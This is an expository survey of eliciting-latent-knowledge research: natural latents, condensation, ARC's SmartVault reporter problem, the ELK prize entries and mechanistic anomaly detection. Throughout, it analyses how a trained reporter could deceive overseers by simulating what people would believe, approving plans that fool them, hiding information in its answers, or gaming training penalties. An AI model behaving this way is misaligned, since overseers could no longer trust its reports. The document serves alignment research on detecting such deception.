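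A linear transformation can be a rotation, so the ambiguity between z₁ and u remains. The theorem guarantees that if a weighted sum can read something from one network, another weighted sum can read it from the other, but it does not match single variables with single variables. Someone who has such a probe for the diamond in one network can use C to calculate a probe for the second. This is less than a person needs, because a human's model of the vault is not a list of numbers in the same family. Earlier research on independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent hidden variables from mixtures of them, came closer to connecting a representation with the world. Roeder and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Hyvärinen and colleagues in which a trained model recovers the true hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a shift. That theorem also assumes that the observations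 determine the hidden variables, which is false when a faked picture hides whether the diamond is there.

As a test, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The theorem applies to the representations just before the final step, and these were much more strongly correlated across the models than the representations in three earlier layers. This fits the theory, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover these models because their representations differ in size and their predictions aren't identical.

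### Nearly equal predictions

Two real models never agree exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that near agreement doesn't guarantee similar representations. For any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two networks of the same kind whose predictions differ by no more than that amount but whose representations are far from being linear transformations of each other.

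Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. One network's output vectors are arranged around a circle like the hours on a clock, and each input points towards its correct label. A second network has the same labels in a shuffled order, with each input still pointing towards its correct label, so both networks pick the same label for every input. Lengthening all the output vectors makes both networks almost certain of that label, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. But the inputs don't move, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation after the best linear alignment, which would be 1 for equivalent representations, never rose above 0.001.

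This is because KL divergence weights each discrepancy by the probability of the output, so outputs to which both networks assign negligible probability hardly affect it. Two networks might both assign a 99.9% probability to a picture showing a cat, while one rates "spaceship" ten times as likely as "chair" and the other rates it a tenth as likely. That difference hardly changes the divergence, but the proof for identical predictions uses the ratios between the probabilities of all the outputs, including the improbable ones.

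Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and restricted the representation to two numbers. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations after alignment was only 0.55. Equal performance therefore does not imply equivalent representations. The result is weaker evidence about models with nearly equal predictions, because the KL divergence between these two networks was above 1 in both directions. The representation was also very small for ten categories.

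To restore a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance between predictions. It is the largest discrepancy in how the log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so an improbable label matters as much as a probable one. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, measured on a scale where zero is a perfect match, is at most 2Mε. With M = 768, ε would have to be below about 0.00065 for the bound to exclude anything, and even their CIFAR-10 networks with two-number representations were not close enough for it to apply. In their tests on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other on both measures. The theory covers only the network's final representation, since nobody has comparable identifiability results for earlier layers.

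### Alice, Bob and a variable that both must have

Wentworth and Lorell drop the assumption that both models are the same kind of neural network. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, with hidden variables of any type. Alice wants a guarantee that her hidden variable, A, is a function of Bob's hidden variable, B, whatever model Bob has. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this function maps the AI's state to a human node.

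The models must meet two conditions. The first is agreement on observables. Alice and Bob divide some of their observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, and give every combination of values the same probability. They may disagree about observations outside these parts. The second is mediation. In each model, the parts are conditionally independent given the hidden variable, which is A in Alice's model and B in Bob's.

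Each hidden variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. For example, the rolls of a loaded die are independent once we know how the die is loaded, so the loading is a mediator.

Alice's guarantee depends on a further property, redundancy. A variable A is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone, so that A = q₁(X₁) = q₂(X₂) for some functions q₁ and q₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which one can tell from any of several small patches of a photograph. A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant.

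The central result is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose B is a mediator and A is redundant. Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so q₁(X₁) and q₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal A, so A is independent of itself, and only a constant can be independent of itself. A therefore has just one value for each value of B, which makes A a function of B. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, and therefore a function of any mediator Bob might use.

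Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, if A is a mediator, Alice has this guarantee only when A is a natural latent. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his hidden variable, which is a valid mediator because X₁ cannot vary with anything once it is fixed. If A is a function of every possible B, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. This makes A redundant, and a redundant mediator is a natural latent. Without the assumption that A is a mediator, Alice could choose a constant, which is a function of every B but carries no information.

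Alice's guarantee must hold for every Bob who meets the conditions, including one who simply memorises X₁. A human variable that isn't a natural latent may still be a function of what a particular AI represents, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

It also follows that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, but only when each is taken as a whole. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both reveal z₁ and z₂ from the earlier example, and Bob uses u and v. The theorem guarantees that z₁ is a function of u and v together, but not that it is a function of either one alone. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) raised a similar point in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's earlier research. One mind might track a gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. They objected that the theory described all the shared information at once and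 did not explain why it should divide into separate concepts.

### Coins and gas

The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and one in which X₁ and X₂ are independent given B. The redundancy error, ε_red, is an upper bound on A's entropy given only one of the observables. A's entropy given B is then at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

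Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median as the first. They calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, about the first median.

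The uncertainty about the median comes mainly from cases where the bias is close to ½. As a rough estimate, a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03. If the bias is within 0.03 of ½, which has a prior probability of 0.06, the median is nearly a toss-up and has about 1 bit of uncertainty. Otherwise, the median is almost certain. The bound can also be tightened to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. A direct calculation with the normal approximation gives about 0.041 bits.

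Their example of a natural latent in physics is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Each small region contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of the temperature, and all the regions give nearly the same estimate, so temperature is approximately redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so the detailed states of two regions that are not too close together should be nearly independent once we know the temperature, which makes temperature approximately a mediator as well. Any other model that made the same predictions about two such regions and explained their connection would have to contain the temperature in some form, even if no node had that name. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive example and do not calculate the errors.

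### When no natural latent exists

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that a pair has an exact one only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observable alone, and the two observables are independent given that quantity.

This easily fails, as in the earlier example of two cameras that are each right 90% of the time. The diamond is an exact mediator, but seeing one picture only reduces the uncertainty about it from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The bound of 0.94 bits is almost useless because it is nearly as large as the initial uncertainty. No other variable is an exact natural latent either. Every combination of the two pictures can occur, so only a constant can be worked out exactly from either picture alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the pictures usually agree.

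More data can create an approximate natural latent. If each camera takes nine pictures with independent errors, the uncertainty about the diamond after seeing one camera's pictures drops to about 0.005 bits, and the bound drops to 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way, for instance treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500, because their general error bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

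They have also studied a weaker kind of natural latent, which may remain partly random even when all the observations are known. It covers more cases, but its guarantees are less satisfactory. They announced a proof that, up to approximation, the existence of a weak natural latent implies the existence of a strong one. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question is still open.

### An AI that predicts better than people

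The AI can have more information than the human, as long as Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities before either observes anything. If Bob then sees X₁ and updates B, the function from B to A still holds, and Alice can learn A from Bob's state without observing anything else.

An AI with a better model than ours poses a difficulty, because the two models then disagree about the observations. People want to translate a powerful predictor largely because it forecasts things that they can't, but Wentworth and Lorell's condition restricts the guarantee to the parts of the world that people already predict as well as the AI does. One of the two researchers has acknowledged that the results do not always hold when the predictions differ slightly, but suggests that a version based on Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express, partly avoids this problem.

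Suppose Alice believes that two 1,000-digit binary codes always match, while Bob believes there is a 1% chance that they are unrelated. The KL divergence of Bob's predictions from Alice's is only about 0.015 bits. In Alice's model, the shared code is an exact natural latent. Bob may use the second code as his hidden variable, which in his model leaves about 10 bits of uncertainty about the first code. Bob can still translate correctly 99% of the time, so the problem is mostly in how error is measured, but the bound doesn't carry over as it stands.

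The measure can also mislead when the predictions agree exactly. In the first SmartVault example, the diamond is there with probability 0.9 and the probability of tampering is 0.05. If we add a second camera that the same tampering affects in the same way, the two pictures are always identical, so "the cameras show a diamond" is an exact natural latent. An AI could predict both pictures perfectly using only this variable.

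"The diamond is there" is an approximate natural latent in the same situation. Its mediation error is about 0.03 bits, and one picture leaves about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem correctly implies that the AI's variable determines it to within 0.09 bits. The actual remaining uncertainty is 0.045 bits, about a tenth of the diamond's original entropy. That uncertainty comes from the one case in 200 where the diamond is gone and the cameras show a fake. This case adds little to an average in bits, but it is the one the vault's owners need to detect.

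### Who divides up the observations?

The theorem also takes the division into X₁ and X₂ as given, and the result can depend on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles on a line that are always either both to the right of zero or both to the left. If the observables are the two positions, you can tell from either one which side the particles are on, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Positions of 0.8 and 0.6 give a centre of 0.7 and a difference of 0.2, while positions of −0.6 and −0.8 give a centre of −0.7 and the same difference. Now you can tell the side only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant. This is the same rotation as from z₁ and z₂ to u and v, but applied to what the parties observe.

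Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division into variables, because causes act locally. Nobody would naturally mix the states of five distant patches of space into one variable, and an agent's senses don't deliver them mixed. Redescribing a single patch is harmless, since it doesn't change the information in it. One of the critics objected that the centre of mass is a reasonable description of many particles. Wentworth's reply seems adequate for the SmartVault, since the owners and the predictor receive the same footage from cameras in fixed places. It is harder to say what the corresponding patches would be for an AI that forecasts elections or share prices.

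### A translation that nobody can compute

Knowing that A is a function of B does not tell us how to calculate A from B. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a function used in cryptography that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If an AI stores the scrambled version of a variable, it has all the information in the original, so measures based on entropy treat the two as equivalent, but nobody could recover the original from it in a reasonable time. When people claim that different minds learn the same concepts, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and entropy does not measure how hard translation is. Wentworth agreed in 2023 and said that this problem had become his main subject of research. The 2025 theorem still uses entropy throughout. Linear identifiability is better in this respect because anyone with enough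 examples from both networks can estimate the matrix.

The proof does suggest a way to compute A from B. Because every X₁ that can occur with a given value of B leads to the same value of A, we can generate one X₁ from Bob's model and apply Alice's function q₁ to it. In the SmartVault, this means having the predictor generate a camera image and asking a person what it shows. The procedure is practical whenever the AI's model can easily generate observations from its hidden state, but it answers only questions that a person could answer by looking at the image, so it can't detect a fake that looks perfect.

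Chan and colleagues further objected in 2023 that the theorems described what happens in the limit, at infinite distances. Most useful concepts apply only within a limited range. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, because it applies to two finite observations and states its errors. Chan and colleagues also objected that no theorem showed that learning systems would adopt such variables, and there is still no such theorem. Wentworth and Lorell offer informal reasons to expect that learning systems will, along with evidence that trained networks often develop similar representations. Any mediator contains at least as much information as a natural latent, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. A system that must not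 depend on any single input has a reason to track whatever several inputs reveal.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* starts from the questions a model must answer and tries to explain why the model's information should fall into separate variables. In a review titled *Condensation*, Demski (2025) presents the theory as a problem about notebooks. A clerk at an information desk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, without counting storage or thinking.

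Suppose a vault has an east door, a west door and one alarm that covers both. Each door is locked half the time and the alarm is on half the time, all independently. Answering a question about a door means stating whether it is locked and whether the alarm is on. The table shows how many bits three ways of organising the notebooks require, and compares them with the entropy of the answers, which is the minimum possible.

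| Notebooks | East door | West door | Both doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One per door, with the alarm in each | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One per door, and a shared one for the alarm | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy of the answers | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the arrangement with a shared notebook reaches the minimum for every set of questions. Demski reports that Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. In the probabilistic version of the theory, the notebooks are hidden variables and the questions are "given" variables, which need not be directly observable. Each notebook is measured by its entropy, given the more general notebooks that the clerk always fetches with it. Eisenstat's comparison theorem states that if two systems of hidden variables both come close to perfect condensation of the same given variables, they approximately correspond.

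Condensation helps with the example of the vault with two locks. If the questions are about the left lock and the right lock, a person with one notebook for each lock reads 1 bit per question. An AI whose notebooks contain "left lock shut" and "locks in the same position" has to read both to answer the question about the right lock, which takes 2 bits for a 1-bit answer. The person's variables are therefore better under condensation. But if the questions are about the left lock and whether the locks are in the same position, the AI's variables are better. The theory can determine which hidden variables are better only after someone has chosen the questions, much as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only after someone has divided the observations.

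If visitors ask all three questions, perfect condensation is impossible. Any two of the answers are independent, so sharing a notebook between two questions doesn't help, and three separate notebooks take 3 bits. But any two answers determine the third, so the entropy of all three is only 2 bits. Demski points out that sometimes perfect condensation can't even be approximated, and traces this to interaction information, which measures what three variables share and, unlike entropy, can be negative.

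Demski has other reservations about the theory. It ignores computation time, so a notebook could hold the answer in a form that takes centuries to work out. It also assumes that visitors ask several questions at once and that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, rules he finds hard to justify except by their results. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the clerk would do best to keep a separate compressed answer to each question, and the notebooks would have nothing in common. Penalizing storage as well might bring shared concepts back, but nobody has worked this out.

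Condensation and natural latents often identify the same hidden variable. For flips of one biased coin, the notebook with every tag contains the bias, which is also the natural latent. Condensation adds a notebook for each individual flip, which the theory of natural latents leaves out. Eisenstat regards Wentworth's approach as too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and he wanted a theory of what different agents have in common. Demski observes that condensation's mathematics also singles out one correct set of variables when its conditions hold, so it doesn't reflect this difference. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) set out to compare the two theories mathematically, which nobody had yet done.

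The examples are still simple. *Research directions in condensation* describes a bag of dice with random biases, each rolled many times, as a case of almost perfect condensation, and its author would like better examples. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski emphasises that typical questions can be answered from a small part of a condensed representation. He has suggested treating a network's activations as the given variables and condensing them into interpretable features, or designing new networks that store information as condensed representations. Neither approach would make the comparison theorem apply to an ordinary predictor and a person, because the theorem requires both to organise their information efficiently around the same questions. Training a network to forecast camera images does not reward it for organising its information around the questions the vault's owners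 want to ask.

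## Why can training on human answers produce the wrong mapping?

A trained predictor's variables carry no labels, so nobody can write down the mapping, and the obvious plan is to learn it from examples. Christiano and colleagues add a second component, the reporter, which takes a question and the predictor's internal state and returns an answer. They would train it on scenes that people can judge with confidence. For instance, a weak AI could run the SmartVault, so that any tampering with the camera is clumsy and easy to see. The hope is that the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI proposes plans that nobody can follow.

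### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator sets the human nodes from what the predictor represents, and reads the answer off those nodes. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

An invented example shows the difference. Before looking at the camera, a person thinks the diamond is in the room with probability 0.95. The camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 if it is there and 0.01 if it is not. Once the person has seen a picture of the diamond, the probability becomes:

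P(in room | picture) = (0.95 × 0.99) ÷ (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9995

The predictor has information that the person lacks. Its model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "gone, with a screen before the camera" and 0.03 to the diamond being in the room. The translator therefore reports 0.03, while the simulator reports 0.9995.

Suppose training scores each answer by its log loss, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the reporter gave to the correct label. The table compares the scene that has the screen with an ordinary scene, in which the predictor also puts the diamond's probability at 0.9995.

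| Scene and source of the label | Label | Simulator's loss (bits) | Translator's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene, labelled by a viewer | in room | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Hidden screen, labelled by a viewer | in room | 0.0008 | 5.06 |
| Hidden screen, labelled by someone who knows | gone | 10.9 | 0.04 |

The two reporters have identical losses in the ordinary scene, so a million more scenes like it would not distinguish them. Adding scenes with a hidden screen favors the simulator if the labels come from someone watching the footage, since each wrong label adds about 5 bits to the translator's loss and almost nothing to the simulator's. These scenes favor the translator only if the labeler knows about the screen.

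Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside the problem of wrong labels. They think there are plausible ways to remove errors from a training set, and that the translator is hard to single out even when every label is correct. A method that could reliably single it out would probably also tolerate a few wrong labels. If training produces the simulator instead, the owners gain nothing, because a search for plans with reassuring reports will favour plans that fool people.

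### Labels from people who know more

As the last row of the table suggests, one remedy is to collect labels from someone who knows what the footage hides. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive other people who are watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator uses one of them. An observer who thinks of three other flaws will find no sign that anyone used them and conclude that the picture is genuine. If people think of flaws at random, an observer who considers three will include the right one only 3% of the time. A reporter that simulates the observer will then often be wrong in training, while the translator will be right whenever the predictor has understood the trick.

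However, a better simulator passes this test. It does the best inference it can with everything in the human's model, in effect checking all hundred flaws instead of copying one hurried observer. In training, it is wrong only when the predictor has also missed the trick, and then the translator is wrong too. After training, a stronger AI might use a fact about transistors that no person knows to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. This simulator would report that all is well, because the trick isn't in the human's model.

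In the next proposal, AI assistants help people do science until the operator understands such tricks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and as helpful as their abilities allow, but object that this could take too much computation. They want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, since otherwise developers who skip it would have an advantage. Gradient descent may find a fact with far less computation than science does, so a simulator that uses the best human-understandable model within the computation budget could still pass every test in training. People could also adopt the AI's own model, but that model may not represent the diamond they want to ask about.

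### Penalties on the reporter itself

If the answers cannot separate the two reporters, perhaps their inner workings can. Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, so that training minimises

loss on the answers + penalty on the reporter

When both reporters answer every training question equally well, training selects the one with the lower penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is always lower for the translator.

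**Complexity.** The simulator has to contain the whole human model and a procedure for inference, even to answer one question. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity, such as one that discourages large parameters, might favour it. But the simulator's size depends on the human's model and stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. For example, if the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator can count the people in a room with a short rule. The rule gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question only delays that point. The penalty still works where the predictor is small or its variables are close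 to human ones.

**Computation time.** The simulator can be slow because it must work backwards from the footage through the human's model for every question. The translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. Its advantage could grow with the size of the predictor, since a larger predictor has done more inference for it to reuse, although even looking things up might be slow in a very large predictor, with perhaps 10¹³ nodes.

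For the translator to win, the training questions must be hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. An encrypted message is hard to decode from the footage, but the predictor may be unable to decode it either, in which case neither reporter can answer questions about it. If the remaining questions are easy, the simulator needs only a fixed, modest amount of computation and eventually wins. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a weaker counterexample than the earlier ones, because somebody might design a dataset with the right kind of hard question. Even if translating saved time on only some questions, the best reporter would contain a translator somewhere, and researchers might be able to extract it.

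The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes the final footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation the predictor did to produce the activations the reporter reads. Suppose the predictor uses one unit of computation per frame. A thief puts up a screen and takes the diamond in frame 20, and the screen rips in frame 90. The translator can answer "gone" after about 20 units. The simulator needs about 90, because whether people will notice the theft depends on what happens in frame 90.

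People's beliefs can also be settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief installs a perfect screen in frame 10 and will decide in frame 20 whether to take the diamond, which he will do only if nobody can find out. By frame 10 it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so receives a penalty of 10 units, while an honest one receives 20. The penalty helps only when the truth is settled before people's beliefs about it.

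**Working with many predictors.** A translator is tied to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, and that check would be meaningless for a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A simulator uses only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with. One rationale is that a translator's parameters contain a good deal of information about the predictor, so the description length of the two together might be little more than that of the predictor alone.

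A simulator can be made to look equally specific by storing a description of one predictor, running a quick spot check against it before each answer, and returning nonsense if the check fails. The simulator then works only with that predictor. This trick takes little computation, but storing the description takes parameters, so it succeeds only when the predictor has a short description. The predictor must also have an enormous number of nodes, or the penalties on complexity and time would rule out the simulator. A predictor that applied the same few physical laws to every atom would meet both conditions. The trick might fail even then, because such a predictor must also encode which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, including everything it has learned about human psychology, so its description may not be short. Christiano and colleagues think this penalty is promising when the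 reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they expect to be typical.

**Consistency across inputs.** All the penalties so far judge answers one scene at a time, but people could also compare answers across scenes. In two almost identical videos, the edge of the screen might be visible in one and just out of view in the other. A simulator reports tampering in the first and a safe diamond in the second, which should make people suspicious. This is like questioning suspects in separate rooms, where each must tell a story that fits answers they haven't heard. If people choose the sets of scenes at random, a dishonest reporter has to prepare for a vast number of possible comparisons, so answering honestly may be less work.

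Christiano and colleagues nevertheless suspect that some false story always passes the consistency checks. People clearly need a preference for simple explanations, which they would not need if consistency alone were enough to establish the truth. The effort of finding such a story would depend mainly on the human's model and the checks that people can apply, so with a complicated enough predictor, finding one could again take less effort than translating. They call this reasoning far from watertight and think some consistency check may give the translator a lasting advantage.

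They first believed that the hard part was finding any objective that favoured the translator. After working through the penalties, they thought several could defeat the simplest simulator, and they no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or only many technical ones. Their counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work.

### Would a guarantee prove too much?

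There is a more general argument that no method could come with such a guarantee. Suppose a method takes correctly labelled cases from an "easy set", which people can judge without error, and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no". Suppose also that the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Since that "yes" must be right, the new case can join the training data. Running the method again, on a new predictor if necessary, adds another case. As long as researchers can keep finding predictors that compute something useful, the process can continue until it covers every case.

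If a treatment turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would all work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use the molecules in ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Whether the dog still counts as "healthy" or the diamond as "in the vault" depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the training labels are a finite list of plain facts. The method must either stop extending a concept at the right point or extend it correctly without limit. Both seem to require knowledge of human values that the labels don't supply. The argument's proponents say they have not turned it into a formal proof.

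Critics found several gaps. One is that a method can keep solving new cases without ever solving all of them. For example, a classifier might handle essays of up to 100,000 characters, and each round might extend it to essays with one more blank space at the end. It would improve every round but never handle an essay with 100,001 characters of real text. The proponents accept this and suggest requiring a method to solve some fixed share of the remaining cases, which is a much stronger demand.

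Another objection is that repetition can't add information. An ideal reasoner would draw every conclusion the labels support in one step. Proponents reply that the rounds could be a slow way of drawing those conclusions. In that case, we still need to know how much a set of easy answers implies about hard cases.

The guarantee also has to be perfect to lead to an all-knowing reporter. A vault with 20 switches has about a million settings. If half of them are safe, and the process starts with 20 known cases and adds one safe setting per round, it needs about 524,000 rounds. A reporter that gives one false "yes" in every 1,024 would add about 512 false labels, and later reporters would learn from them.

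For the SmartVault, the most relevant reply is that, as in narrow elicitation, the reporter can label a case unclear and the owners can choose a plan for which the answer is clearly "yes". The dog example still shows why it is hard to tell which cases are unclear, since "is the dog healthy?" sounds like a clear question to anyone who has never heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed. The argument is a strong case against a method that is never wrong and can always be extended, but it gives little reason to doubt one that answers ordinary questions reliably and doesn't answer unfamiliar ones.

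### Reasons to expect the right mapping anyway

Training might also produce the translator without any special method, which Christiano and colleagues find plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to work out what is happening to forecast the footage, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that result into words. The simulator has to run a second model of the world, the human's, from scratch. If the predictor has anything close to a variable for the diamond, reading it off should be simpler and faster than simulating the human, and ordinary training tends to favour simple solutions to some degree.

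Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives this some support when the diamond's presence is a natural latent. But the theorem puts no upper bound on the work needed to extract that latent from the predictor, and the penalties on complexity and time fail in exactly the cases where extraction takes a lot of work.

The simulator may also be easier to learn than it seems. A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it needs a good model of what people notice, believe and say. A reporter could reuse that model instead of learning its own. Language models are an obvious example, since they are trained largely to predict human writing.

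Christiano and colleagues observe that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice tend to hold one of two views. Some expect honest answers to generalise even in very capable systems, or expect some other practical method to work. Others expect the problem to arise eventually, but hope that weaker systems, whose work people can still check piece by piece, will help to solve it first. Neither view is unreasonable. The theory shows only that a reporter can score perfectly on questions people can check whether or not it would answer other questions honestly. Which kind of reporter a real network learns is an empirical question, and researchers have since trained reporters to investigate it.

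### What came of ARC's forecasts

When ARC published its report in December 2021, it hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's whole picture of the problem.

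ARC then invited outsiders to submit proposals for prizes. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal would earn $5,000 if it survived every counterexample published so far. One that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000. ARC was pleased with the quality of the proposals but found that most explored approaches it had already considered.

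Many entrants looked for behavior unique to the translator. When a real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same footage, only the translator gives different answers for the two. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. But a simulator can vary its answers too, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible. In the invented example above, it would answer "gone" in about one scene in 1,900, whether or not the diamond was gone.

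A more popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would be of little help. However, a reporter can hide useful information in its choice of words. If people remove that freedom, it can encode the information in its answers about details the footage doesn't reveal, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. People can exclude irrelevant questions, but the footage also doesn't reveal whether someone has tampered with the camera. The reporter could then base its answer to that question, which matters most, on what it needs to encode. The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial further assumption about the world, and gave prizes to entries that it thought would fail under this assumption.

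Sam Marks proposed that answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then halves the time on each new attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "gone" to "in room". However, it is hard to define a slight change inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes.

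Other entrants wanted to compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could answer questions from it but could not reconstruct the footage. In principle, the shortest code for the answers is one based on what people would believe, because it discards everything in the predictor that means nothing to them. ARC was not sure anyone could compute such a code, and thought this approach would make a bad reporter's job harder. Abram Demski's entry went beyond comparing answers by using the reporter to make changes inside the predictor, rerunning the later steps and examining how the other answers changed.

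After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned from translating the predictor's state to explaining its outputs. On its website, ARC described the open problem of formalising the presumption of independence as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to connect them. Mathematicians often reason this way. A whole number near one million is prime with a probability of about 0.072, so if primes were unrelated, a number and the number two places above it would both be prime with a probability of about 0.0052. But if one of them is odd, so is the other, which doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for divisibility by three, five and larger primes bring it down to about 0.0069. This kind of argument, called a heuristic explanation, is not a proof, but each correction is a reason why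 the result differs from chance.

ARC hoped to use these explanations in a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, the predictor forecasts a diamond in frame after frame. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if the frames were unrelated, so something inside the predictor must explain it. In the scenes that people trust, the explanation is that a diamond stays on its pedestal. If a new plan also leads to footage of a diamond, but the familiar explanation doesn't account for it, the method raises an alarm. This avoids much of the mapping problem because nobody has to identify a node for the diamond or the screen. But the owners learn only that the footage has an unusual cause, and a harmless new cause could also raise the alarm.

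Nobody could produce the explanations of real networks that the method needs. The Alignment Research Center said it aimed to combine mechanistic interpretability (the study of the algorithms inside a network) with formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification). It also studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently on chosen inputs.

One way to test an explanation is to check whether it predicts something that trials would miss. If a network fails on one input in a billion, running it on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research on such rare outputs, reports that methods that use the network's internals can beat naive sampling. The researchers then moved to simpler networks and proposed the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that whatever random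 sampling can estimate, some method that uses a network's structure can estimate at least as well.

Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes beating random sampling as the organisation's new main goal, more concrete than its predecessors. The post also says that progress in 2025 had been the fastest its author had seen since 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) gave a first result. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each layer feeds the next. ARC's researchers estimated the average output of networks with random, untrained weights over random inputs, without running the networks. For wide networks, their estimates were more accurate than those from sampling, both in theory and in practice. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to improve on their algorithms, with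 at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

This is still far from the SmartVault, because an untrained network has learned nothing and so has no ontology to identify. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* names trained networks as the next step, and the post describes them as essential for any practical use of the methods.

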